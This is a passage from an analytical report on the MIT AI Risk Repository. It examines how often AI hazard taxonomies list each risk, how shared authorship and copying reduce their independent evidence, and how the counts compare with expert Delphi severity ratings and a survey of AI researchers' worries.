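The most useful test would be to rank the hazards separately within each group of authors. If the mix of authors explains the counts, the rankings should differ between groups, and a hazard's overall position should depend on how many documents each group supplies. If the groups rank hazards similarly, the mix matters little. The public database allows this test because it includes the marks for each document and the authors' employers. Recording the authors' disciplines would improve the test, since a safety researcher and an ethicist may both work for Google.

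We can make a rough comparison using the documents that Slattery and colleagues cite in describing four hazards in the first version of the repository. Companies supplied 11 of the 41 classified documents (27%), so one would expect them to supply about that share of the citations for each hazard.

| Hazard | Taxonomies cited | From companies |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 13 | 7 |
| Environmental harm | 10 | 5 |
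| Governance failure | 8 | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 5 | 0 |

Company authors do cover some subjects that reflect badly on their employers. They wrote roughly half of the documents cited on concentrated power and on environmental harm, two problems to which large AI companies contribute. Allianz, an insurer, also raised the possibility of a totalitarian regime, although insurers are unlikely to receive claims for one. But none of the documents cited on competitive dynamics comes from a company, and the only company document cited on governance failure is from Allianz, which does not build AI models.

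The numbers are too small to prove much. If employers made no difference, five documents picked at random from the 41 would include none from a company about 19% of the time. Three of the company documents on power and the environment come from one group, Weidinger's, and the descriptions do not necessarily cite every document that mentions a hazard. Still, the result suggests one reason why competitive dynamics had such a low count in 2024. The people best placed to describe the pressure to release AI systems early work at the companies under that pressure, and they may have been unwilling or unable to write about it.

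Other comparisons would test the remaining explanations. To test scope, a researcher could count only documents that set out to cover all AI hazards. To test technical fixes, the researcher could have independent engineers rate how fixable each hazard is without seeing the counts, and check whether taxonomies list a hazard more often after a fix appears. The same before-and-after comparison would work for liability, using the dates of new laws. These tests all treat each document as a separate judgment, which is doubtful when authors borrow from earlier lists.

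## Copying between taxonomies and how much independent evidence they hold

The 65 taxonomies in the MIT repository in April 2025 represent fewer than 65 separate judgments about AI hazards, because some have the same lead author, several come from the same employer, and many reuse categories from earlier lists. The MIT team also found some of them by following citations, which favors authors who have read one another. Agreement among such authors is weaker evidence than agreement among people working separately.

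### Shared authors and borrowed categories

Three people led seven of the 41 documents that the team could classify in the first version. Laura Weidinger led three. Bernd Wirtz, a German scholar of public administration, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety each led two. These seven make up 17% of the 41 documents but supply 74 of the 319 marks (23%).

Borrowing extends well beyond documents that share authors. In 24 of the first 43 documents, the stated method was some kind of literature review. Reviewers start from what other people have written, so a hazard in one influential paper can appear in several reviews and be counted each time. Weidinger's three documents had 1,024 citations on Google Scholar in May 2024, 40% of the total for the 21 documents the team listed as most cited. People writing a new taxonomy were therefore more likely to know her work than anyone else's, though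 a citation doesn't prove that anyone copied a category.

One of the 24 reviews shows how hazards pass from one taxonomy to another. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, found 162 suitable papers by searching with 29 keywords. He added 17 more documents by following those papers' reference lists and watching for new publications, accepting only overviews, reviews and taxonomies at this stage. He drew 378 ethical issues in 19 topics from all 179 documents. He cites the same earlier review of language models under at least seven of those topics, including bias, privacy and lost jobs. The MIT team then added Hagendorff's review to its repository, with marks in 14 subdomains. If he took a hazard from a taxonomy that the team also collected, that hazard gets two marks, one for the original taxonomy and one for his review.

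The copying has limits. The MIT team excluded documents that discussed existing taxonomies without proposing one. Authors also use the same words differently. Some use "privacy" to mean keeping a model from leaking its training data and others to mean freedom from government surveillance, which is hard to explain if everyone copied the same text. The first 41 documents covered between 2 and 16 of the 23 subdomains, with a median of 7, so few authors can have copied a broad list in full.

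The coding can also make documents look more alike than they are. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, one author has extracted and classified the entries for each update since the second version. If that person tends to read vague phrases about "trust" as a lack of transparency, for example, documents written independently will get the same code.

### One laboratory's share of the marks

Google DeepMind shows how much one group can affect the count. Weidinger's 2021 and 2022 taxonomies cover 13 subdomains each, her 2023 taxonomy covers 15, and a 2024 document led by her colleague Iason Gabriel covers 16. Gabriel was also a co-author of the 2021 and 2022 taxonomies. The four documents supply 57 of the 319 marks, or 18% of the marks from 10% of the documents. They cover 14 subdomains on average, twice as many as the other 37. A hazard that all four list gets almost 10 percentage points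 of its document share from one laboratory. (Shevlane's paper, also from DeepMind, adds only two marks.)

One can see how much this matters by merging the four DeepMind documents into one that lists every hazard in any of them, which leaves 38 documents. If k of the original 41 list a hazard, including all four from DeepMind, its share changes from k/41 to (k − 3)/38. If none of the four lists it, its share rises slightly to k/38.

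The recount below is approximate because it relies partly on which documents the MIT team cites in its description of each hazard. A range means that the description doesn't make clear how many of the four list the hazard.

| Hazard | Documents, out of 41 | Share | Share with the four merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 26 | 63% | 61–63% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 13 | 32% | 26% |
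| Environmental harm | 13 | 32% | 26–29% |
| Lack of transparency | 12 | 29% | 29–32% |
| Competitive dynamics | 5 | 12% | 13% |
| AI welfare and rights | 1 | 2% | 3% |

The devaluation of human effort falls most, to below lack of transparency. Weidinger's taxonomy had an entry on damage to creative work, and all four DeepMind documents appear to cover the subject. Unfair discrimination stays above 60% because many other authors list it. The rarest hazards remain rare, so DeepMind's large share of the marks doesn't explain why so few taxonomies mention competitive dynamics or AI welfare.

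Merging the documents probably overcorrects. Weidinger's 2023 taxonomy covers AI system safety, which her two earlier ones do not, so she and her colleagues had evidently reconsidered what belonged on the list. But the original count treats an updated list as if someone new had written it. The fairest figure for each hazard is probably between the two counts.

### The effective number of documents

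Statisticians have a more general way to allow for overlap. The effective number of documents is how many independent documents would carry as much information as a larger set that partly repeats itself. For n documents with an average correlation of r between pairs, it is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. Each document scores 1 if it lists a hazard and 0 if it doesn't, and v is the variance of each score. If the documents are independent, the variance of their average is v/n. Correlation raises it to (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), because shared errors don't cancel out in the average. The effective number is the number of independent documents whose average would have the same variance.

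With 65 documents and an r of 0.1, the effective number is 65/7.4, or about 9. The table shows the result for other values of r and for the 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues had collected by March 2026.

| Average correlation (r) | Effective number of 65 documents | Effective number of 74 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

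The effective number of independent taxonomies can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them, however many documents the team adds. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand taxonomies would count as fewer than ten independent ones. A few taxonomies by people with no connection to the existing authors could add more information than dozens from the same group, because they would lower r.

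The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured the correlation for these documents. Shared authorship alone would produce a much lower figure. Suppose the four DeepMind documents were identical to one another, as were Wirtz's two and Hendrycks's two, and all the other documents were independent. Only 8 of the 820 possible pairs among the 41 documents would then be correlated, so r would be about 0.01 and the effective number about 29. (This is lower than the 36 different lists in the set because a plain count gives the repeated lists extra votes.)

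The taxonomies differ too much for copying alone to produce an r of 0.1. The 65 documents would have to fall into about nine groups, each with seven identical lists. But r could reach 0.1 if nearly all the authors had read the same few papers and each paper had influenced them slightly. This seems possible because most of the documents are less than six years old and one group has 40% of the leading documents' citations.

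The formula assumes that every document is equally likely to list the hazard, which isn't true when some cover 2 subdomains and others 16. The correlation may also differ between hazards. r should exclude agreement that would occur without any influence. For example, two unconnected authors may both list privacy because most people who think about AI would. To measure r, researchers would have to compare pairs of documents whose authors are connected with similar pairs whose authors are not.

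The effective number matters when someone treats the taxonomies as a sample of informed opinion. With 65 independent documents, a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With an effective number of nine, the margin is about 33 points, and many of the differences between hazards could be due to chance. Independence doesn't matter to a company that uses the lists as a checklist, or to someone who only wants to know what the documents contain. If 63% of them mention discrimination, that figure is correct even if every mention was copied.

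### Why correlated votes are less reliable

The usual mathematical argument for trusting a large group is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose the members of a jury answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

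The MIT team could classify documents from 63 taxonomists in April 2025. If each had a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a hazard is important, and they judged independently, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. If they instead formed nine groups of seven, and everyone in a group copied the same leader, the 63 votes would reflect only nine independent judgments, and the majority would be right about 73% of the time. If all 63 copied one early list, the majority would be right only 60% of the time, as often as the person who wrote the list.

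A large independent group can also be reliably wrong. If each taxonomist has only a 40% chance of judging correctly, perhaps because the hazard is new and few people understand it, a majority of 63 independent taxonomists will be right only about 5% of the time. Copying does less damage in that case, because a majority of nine independent groups would be right about 27% of the time. So the theorem supports trusting the majority on a hazard only if there is a separate reason to think taxonomists judge that kind of hazard well.

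The theorem also fits taxonomies poorly because omitting a hazard isn't a vote against it. It still shows why the number of documents can give false confidence. Someone who treats 63 lists as 63 independent jurors will expect the majority to be right far more often than it is.

### How repeated citation can strengthen a belief

The effect of repetition is easier to see in medicine, where researchers can check a belief against laboratory data. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that beta amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with the disease inclusion body myositis. He collected 242 papers that discussed the belief and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

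Ten of the papers contained the most relevant data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten, even though three of the critical papers, from independent laboratories, had found no affected muscle fibers in 28 of their combined 35 patients. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't fully explain the neglect of the critical papers, because the laboratory that wrote the four supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones. It never cited one of those two again, although it cited other papers with data 104 times.

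The belief spread largely through review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains in which each paper cites the next. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of the paths, compared with 8% for four papers chosen at random. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Most of that growth added no new evidence. Some authors also cited guesses as facts. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unhedged claim that the deposits come first.

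Other fields have had similar problems. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a "frenzy of mutual citation" in 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove tumors that have spread to the lungs. Only two of the citations went to an article that questioned whether the surgery works. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* found that five of the six most cited researchers on swimming pools and childhood asthma worked in the same group. But 11 of the 12 later articles that could have cited a 2011 article led by someone else did so, which suggests that a dominant group doesn't necessarily keep other work from being noticed.

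The comparison with AI taxonomies has limits. The belief about muscle disease could be tested directly, and authors ignored data against it. Someone who lists an AI hazard usually claims only that the harm is possible, which is often true. Copying is therefore more likely to exaggerate how widely some real hazards are recognized than to fill taxonomies with false ones.

Hagendorff knew that literature on AI can repeat weakly supported claims, and his 2024 review covered "unsubstantiated risk scenarios" as one of its subjects. Yet he ranked his 19 topics by how often they appeared in the literature and introduced them "in descending order of importance", with fairness first and safety second. Ranking by frequency gives a scenario with good evidence no advantage over one that authors have merely repeated.

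A method from a study of irrigation could help show how much independent evidence the taxonomies hold. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* mapped 764 documents that repeated or served as sources for a claim about food, and 2,926 for a claim about water. It traced each chain of citations back to its end. Some chains ended at a document that made the claim without citing anything, and others at a document that did not make the claim.

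Nobody appears to have published a comparable map for AI hazards. Researchers could start with the 13 taxonomies in the April 2025 version of the repository that mention competitive dynamics. They would record the source each one cites for this hazard, then follow the citations back to an incident, an experiment, an original argument or an unsupported claim. If most of the chains led to the same two papers, the 13 mentions would provide little more evidence than two.

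### Informed endorsement or habit

Borrowing can also reflect good judgment. A taxonomist may read an earlier list, check the evidence for each category and keep the ones it supports, which would be a second judgment even if the wording barely changed. Weidinger's taxonomy may be popular because it is good, and an author who ignored it to be original would probably write a worse list. If most borrowing is of this kind, an effective number of nine is too low.

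The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that authors checked what they borrowed. One sign of checking is a changed list, since an author who examines 20 categories will probably reject or change a few, while someone copying from habit is more likely to keep them all. Another sign is newer evidence. Weidinger labeled fraud "anticipated" in 2022, so a later author who cites actual cases of AI fraud has done some checking. An author who still describes it as a future risk in 2026 has probably copied the entry without much thought.

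Researchers could also compare taxonomies that cite Weidinger with taxonomies of similar date and scope that do not. If both groups list discrimination equally often, her influence can't explain much of its high share. If only the first group often lists the devaluation of human effort, her influence probably explains much of that hazard's share. This test would be inconclusive because people who cite her may have shared her interests before they read her work.

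An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could ask experts to list AI hazards, first showing an existing taxonomy to some of them, chosen at random. Any hazards that this group listed much more often than the others did would be ones the taxonomy had prompted. A separate set of experts could then rate how serious each hazard is, without knowing which ones had been prompted. High ratings for the prompted hazards would suggest that the taxonomy had reminded people of something important, while low ratings would suggest that people had included them mainly because the taxonomy did.

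## Expert severity ratings compared with coverage

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated how serious each of the MIT scheme's 24 subdomains is. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. These experts worked from the scheme's own list of hazards. Hung and colleagues took their ratings of the finance industry from the same panel. If taxonomists mostly list the hazards they consider most serious, the highest-rated hazards should also appear in the most taxonomies. Some rarely listed hazards should get high ratings if taxonomists have overlooked serious ones.

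### How the experts rated each hazard

Panel members needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included risk specialists from financial companies, staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers and government policymakers.

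The first round, in September 2025, collected ratings and optional explanations. In the next two rounds, in October and November, the experts saw other people's comments, AI-written summaries of those comments and charts of the group's answers, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for hazards they said they knew well, so the number of raters per hazard ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

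For each hazard, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
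| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

According to the *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online chart from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the repository, experts rated a hazard that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. A hazard that cost $100 billion could therefore count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues quote one expert who doubted that moderate measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. At that rate the cost would reach $100 billion in five years, so rejected loan and job applications could add up to a catastrophic harm.

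The top level equates a loss of $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, while American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the columns may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also raised the lowest catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the scale on six experts, partly because some hazards already cost more than $10 billion a year. As a result, a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level.

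The experts answered for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organizations and governments take no further measures specific to AI. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

Each hazard's average severity is a weighted average of the five levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a hazard with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results gives:

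0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

This score doesn't measure expected harm, because each added point represents losses roughly a hundred or more times larger. Suppose one hazard is certain to cost $1 billion, while another has an even chance of costing $10 million or $100 billion. Both score 4, but the second has an expected loss about 50 times as large. The estimated chance of catastrophe is a better guide to expected harm than the average score, though it doesn't distinguish a disaster that kills two million people from one that kills a billion.

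### Ratings and document shares

The table sets the five highest average severities under business as usual beside the March 2026 document shares.

| Hazard | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe within five years (95% interval) | Document share | Rank by document share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 26% | 19th |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 19% | 20th |
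| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 60% | 2nd |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 40% | 8th |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 38% | 9th (tied) |

Cyberattacks and weapons are near the top on both measures. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same severity but rank 19th and 20th of 24 by document share, as they did among the 65 documents of April 2025. On average, 37% of taxonomies mention each of the five most severe hazards, and the average for the other hazards is also 37%, excluding AI welfare, which the scale could not properly measure. Knowing that a hazard is in the top five for severity therefore doesn't help predict whether many taxonomies mention it.

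The severity ratings weaken the case for treating frequent listing as a sign of importance. Unfair discrimination and privacy rank first and third by document share, but neither is in the top five for severity. The ratings also provide evidence that specialists consider competitive dynamics a severe hazard, which the counts could not show.

A rank correlation across 23 hazards, again excluding AI welfare, would be a fuller test. It would have to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. But Saeri and colleagues print average severities only for the top five hazards, which can't represent the rest because they were selected for their high ratings. The only other rank they report is overreliance, at 20th. Given those six ranks, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6, depending on how the other 17 hazards rank. The ratings for every hazard are in the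 study's public data and in an interactive chart, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, so other researchers could quickly calculate the correlation.

How the categories are divided explains part of the mismatch for dangerous capabilities. The definition the experts read includes skill at developing weapons and at hacking, and Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. Because the repository allows only one subdomain per entry, a taxonomy that describes such a system may be marked as covering weapons but not dangerous capabilities. Many taxonomists may therefore have used a different heading for the hazards the experts feared.

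The gap between rating and coverage has a different explanation for competitive dynamics. Slattery told MIT Sloan that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race between companies causes harm mostly by making them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts who rate the race will probably include the harm from those systems, while taxonomists who sort hazards by the harm people suffer may list the accidents and attacks but leave out the race behind them. Competitive dynamics can therefore have a high severity rating and appear in a small share of documents, even if few taxonomists have overlooked it.

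The same disaster can also count toward several ratings. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat its rivals, regulators are too slow to stop it, and terrorists use it to make a virus. Experts could count the resulting outbreak under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities for this reason. The panel gave 18 of the 24 hazards at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 chances were independent and exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the study did not estimate a combined figure.

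Broad categories tend to get higher ratings as well as more mentions, because a category's chance of catastrophe is at least as high as that of its most dangerous part. Breadth could explain some of the agreement on cyberattacks and weapons.

### Severity compared with concern

The experts also chose up to three hazards that most concerned them for the next five years. All could choose from the full list, whatever their expertise.

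| Top concern | Experts who chose it | Document share | In the top five for severity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 26.8% | 60% | Yes |
| Power centralization | 23.5% | 40% | Yes |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 22.1% | 50% | No |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | 17% | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 26% | Yes |

If the experts had spread their choices evenly, at most 12.5% of them would have chosen each hazard. They chose each of these five much more often than that, but only just over a quarter included even the most popular one in their three choices. The percentages have margins of error of at least five points, so the order within the five is unreliable.

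Only three hazards are in the top five for both severity and concern. Overreliance ranks 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen familiar hazards from outside their own fields, or may have considered harms that weren't on the severity scale. The second explanation fits overreliance well, because none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers loneliness, emotional dependence or loss of skill.

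In 2024, Slattery was surprised that loss of consensus reality, competitive dynamics and AI welfare appeared so rarely in the taxonomies. The panel has since made loss of consensus reality one of its top concerns and given competitive dynamics one of the highest severity ratings. The panel's judgment therefore gives some support to Slattery's suspicion about those two hazards, although he was one of the study's core researchers.

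How hazards rank also depends on the severity measure. The panel gave AI systems that pursue their own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false or misleading information. Yet false information has the higher average severity, presumably because experts thought it more likely to cause harm in the middle of the scale. A regulator trying to prevent the worst disasters would probably rank the two differently from one trying to reduce typical harm.

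### Severity under "pragmatic mitigations"

Average severity was lower for every hazard under the second scenario, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe also fell:

| Hazard | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Approximate relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | 60% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | 45% |
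| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21% | 12% | 45% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 40% |

Saeri and colleagues caution against reading these falls as a measure of tractability. A larger fall may mean that experts thought a hazard was easier to reduce, but they may also have known that work on it was already under way. A hazard with a 22% chance of catastrophe also has further to fall than one with a 10% chance. Comparing relative falls partly solves this second problem, but not the first.

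The scenario also doesn't specify how much work is done. One expert might have imagined a few million dollars' worth of safety tests, and another an international treaty with inspectors. Two hazards could therefore show the same fall even if one required a thousand times as much money. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have pictured different policies. They kept the description short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have influenced the answers without meaning much to the experts.

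The scenario removes much of the problem of competitive dynamics by assumption. Companies in a race cut back on precautions because they expect their rivals to do the same. An expert told to assume that companies and governments are making sensible efforts can give a much lower estimate without believing that anyone knows how to bring those efforts about. The large relative fall for this hazard is therefore poor evidence that it is tractable.

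The estimated chance of catastrophe also stayed above 10% in the second scenario for environmental harm (12%) and inequality (11%). One expert expected large models to keep using a lot of energy, and another thought inequality was too deeply rooted in economic systems for such measures to remove it. These comments suggest that some experts considered tractability, but its effect on the estimates can't be separated from that of other factors.

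The study therefore supplies evidence on severity and probability, but a claim of neglect also requires evidence on how much work each hazard receives, which the study doesn't measure. MIT Sloan announced that the team would next examine public documents from AI developers and other large companies to see whether the companies' responses are in proportion to the experts' concern. That would test for neglect more directly than counting taxonomies does, though the documents may describe more work than the companies actually do.

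### Small differences between ratings

The five highest average severities differ by only 0.05. An expert could produce that difference by moving five of the 100 points up one level. The 95% intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap, and all five include 17% and 18%. Dangerous capabilities may not be more severe than power centralization, and the order of the top five is too uncertain to base a budget on.

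However, overlapping intervals don't prove that two hazards are equally dangerous. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and false information differ by almost nine percentage points. If separate groups of people had rated the two hazards, that gap would be about 2.6 times its standard error, which is more than chance usually produces. But this is the widest gap among the five, so some caution is still necessary.

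Even these intervals may be too narrow. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the experts' answers to see how much the average changes. The method usually treats each answer as independent, but the experts had seen one another's answers before their final round. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and discussion can clear up misunderstandings. But discussion can also spread a mistake through the group, just as copying can spread one among taxonomies.

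The averages also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. An average of 20% could mean that everyone chose 20%, or that a fifth of the experts were certain of disaster and the rest ruled it out. Experts disagreed more about hazards with little historical data, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralization, than about hazards such as cybercrime.

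### Who was on the panel

Some experts answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through professional contacts or other participants. The team could track responses for two of its four recruitment methods. It invited 826 people through those two methods, and 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Of the experts with a reported region, 79% were in Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

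Each hazard had a different group of raters, so the ranking could be wrong if some groups were more pessimistic than others. Exaggerating every hazard by the same amount would not change the ranking. But if specialists in AI weapons are more pessimistic by temperament than specialists in toxic content, weapons will get a higher rating even if the two hazards are equally dangerous. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing hazards in pairs, using only the experts who rated both.

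Some panelists also appear to have written some of the taxonomies in the count. Rokas Gipiškis, whose 2024 catalog covers 20 subdomains, coauthored the Delphi study with three of his colleagues at the AI Standards Lab. Chandler Smith and The Anh Han, who worked on the multi-agent report led by Hammond, are also coauthors. Many of the study's coauthors took part as experts, and they may rate a hazard highly for the same reasons they listed it. This overlap would tend to make ratings and document shares agree, so it can't easily explain why competitive dynamics has a high rating and a low share.

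The panel's expertise also doesn't match the taxonomies' coverage. Across the 24 subdomains, the rank correlation between the number of experts who claimed to know a hazard and the number of taxonomies that mention it is almost exactly zero. Multi-agent risks had 109 self-described experts but appear in only five taxonomies, while environmental harm had 34 and appears in 27. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks, so the panel may not reflect the field, but the result is still evidence against assuming that a rarely listed hazard has few specialists.

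### Comparison with forecasters

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe than the Delphi panel did. The tournament estimates that Saeri and colleagues cite range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, while the panel gave dangerous capabilities alone 21.5%. Different definitions of catastrophe could explain most of that gap. The tournaments counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people, while the Delphi panel's threshold was a million deaths or any of several lesser harms, including a loss of $100 billion.

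Saeri and colleagues reply that the panel's judgments are within a factor of ten of those on public forecasting platforms. They cite a question about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Its financial threshold is a closer match to the panel's, but its death threshold is much lower, and a factor of ten could mean the true figure is 2% instead of 20%. They also acknowledge research in which specialists gave extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. They chose specialists anyway because general forecasters might not know enough to distinguish 24 technical hazards.

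That choice was reasonable for comparing hazards, because halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the individual percentages, if exaggeration doesn't vary much between hazards. But it may vary, since Saeri and colleagues note that people may find it easier to picture a catastrophic cyberattack than decades of slowly worsening inequality.

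Some of the predicted harm might happen even without AI. When Slattery announced the results in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes. If not, experts might be blaming AI for dangers that already existed.

One of the panelists had raised a similar problem, using a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function as an example. Some versions make certain patients' kidneys look healthier than they are, so those patients are less likely to receive transplants and more likely to die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive test that their insurance won't pay for, abandoning the formula might not save them. The panelist asked whether to count all the deaths or only the additional ones.

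An expert who counts every cyberattack involving AI will give a higher rating than one who subtracts the attacks hackers would have carried out anyway. This choice could also change how hazards rank, because subtracting lowers the ratings of problems that existed long before AI, such as wars, fraud and inequality, but not the rating of a race to build AI systems. The harm AI adds is usually the relevant amount for someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety.

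### Harm to AI systems and animals

None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale includes harm to AI systems, so the 48 experts who rated AI welfare were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a judgment of the hazard's importance. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. We therefore can't use these ratings to judge whether taxonomists were right to leave the hazard out.

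The scale also leaves out the suffering of individual animals, although it has a column for environmental damage that includes the extinction of species. An AI system that made it cheaper for farms to keep chickens in worse conditions could therefore be rated as harmless if it didn't affect people or ecosystems. Saeri and colleagues accept that their results probably undercount risks to animals.

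Animal suffering also has no subdomain in the MIT scheme, so the experts couldn't select it as a top concern. If the original documents seldom mention a hazard, the scheme built from them may not have a category for it, and a survey based on the scheme won't include it. Readers may then take its absence from the results as confirmation that experts don't consider it serious.

A broad category can hide a hazard in the same way. Engineered pandemics share one rating with malware and autonomous weapons, so the published results can't show whether experts fear one far more than the others. Saeri and colleagues considered finer categories but decided these would make a three-round survey too long. The experts already had to judge severity in two scenarios and rate the exposure of 14 industries.

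### What AI researchers say when they have no list

An open question avoids some of these problems because people can name any hazard they like. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers which one thing about AI most worried them. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. The team invited 99,516 authors of recent papers and analyzed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question. They sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in as many as three.

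No single worry dominated, with malicious use first at 10.6% and misuse second at 9.9%. The table compares some narrower worries with the closest MIT subdomains, though the definitions don't match exactly.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers | Document share of closest subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 38% |
| Jobs | 7.1% | 43% |
| Bias | 4.5% | 63% |
| Privacy | 4.0% | 57% |
| Errors and unreliable performance | 4.0% | 54% |
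| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 49% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% | 40% |
| Systems nobody can explain | 3.8% | 31% |

Researchers named misinformation about twice as often as bias or privacy, even though more taxonomies mention bias and privacy. The Delphi panel also ranked misinformation among the five most severe risks, so two quite different groups consider it important. Another 5.4% of the researchers' answers concerned the public's poor understanding of AI, and 5.1% concerned hype. Both could lead to harm, for example if a hospital bought a diagnostic system that didn't work as advertised, but the MIT scheme has no subdomain for either, so the Delphi experts couldn't rate them separately.

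Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to AI safety research that concentrates on speculative dangers. The result shows that most AI researchers had more immediate worries in mid-2024, but because each person could name only one worry, it doesn't show that the other 97% thought existential risk was small. Someone who saw a 5% chance of human extinction might still have answered "misinformation" because that harm seemed certain.

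The two surveys also conflict less than they seem to. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people who build, use or study AI, 87% of whom thought its benefits at least balanced its risks. The Delphi study took place more than a year later, after AI systems had improved considerably. A large financial loss could also count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, though few people would call it existential. O'Donovan and colleagues object more generally to surveys that ask researchers for probabilities, because asking for them assumes that researchers can predict the future and hides how uncertain they are. This criticism applies somewhat less to the Delphi study, where experts could spread their points over several outcomes.

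O'Donovan and colleagues also gave the researchers a list of possible harms and asked which ones they thought AI could cause. The researchers most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Members of the British public had the same top three in a 2023 government survey, but their fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

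Privacy was a common choice when researchers could select several harms from a list, but only 4% of them named it as their greatest worry. The share of documents that include a hazard is more like the selection from a list, because taxonomists can also include as many hazards as they like.

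## Incident records compared with coverage

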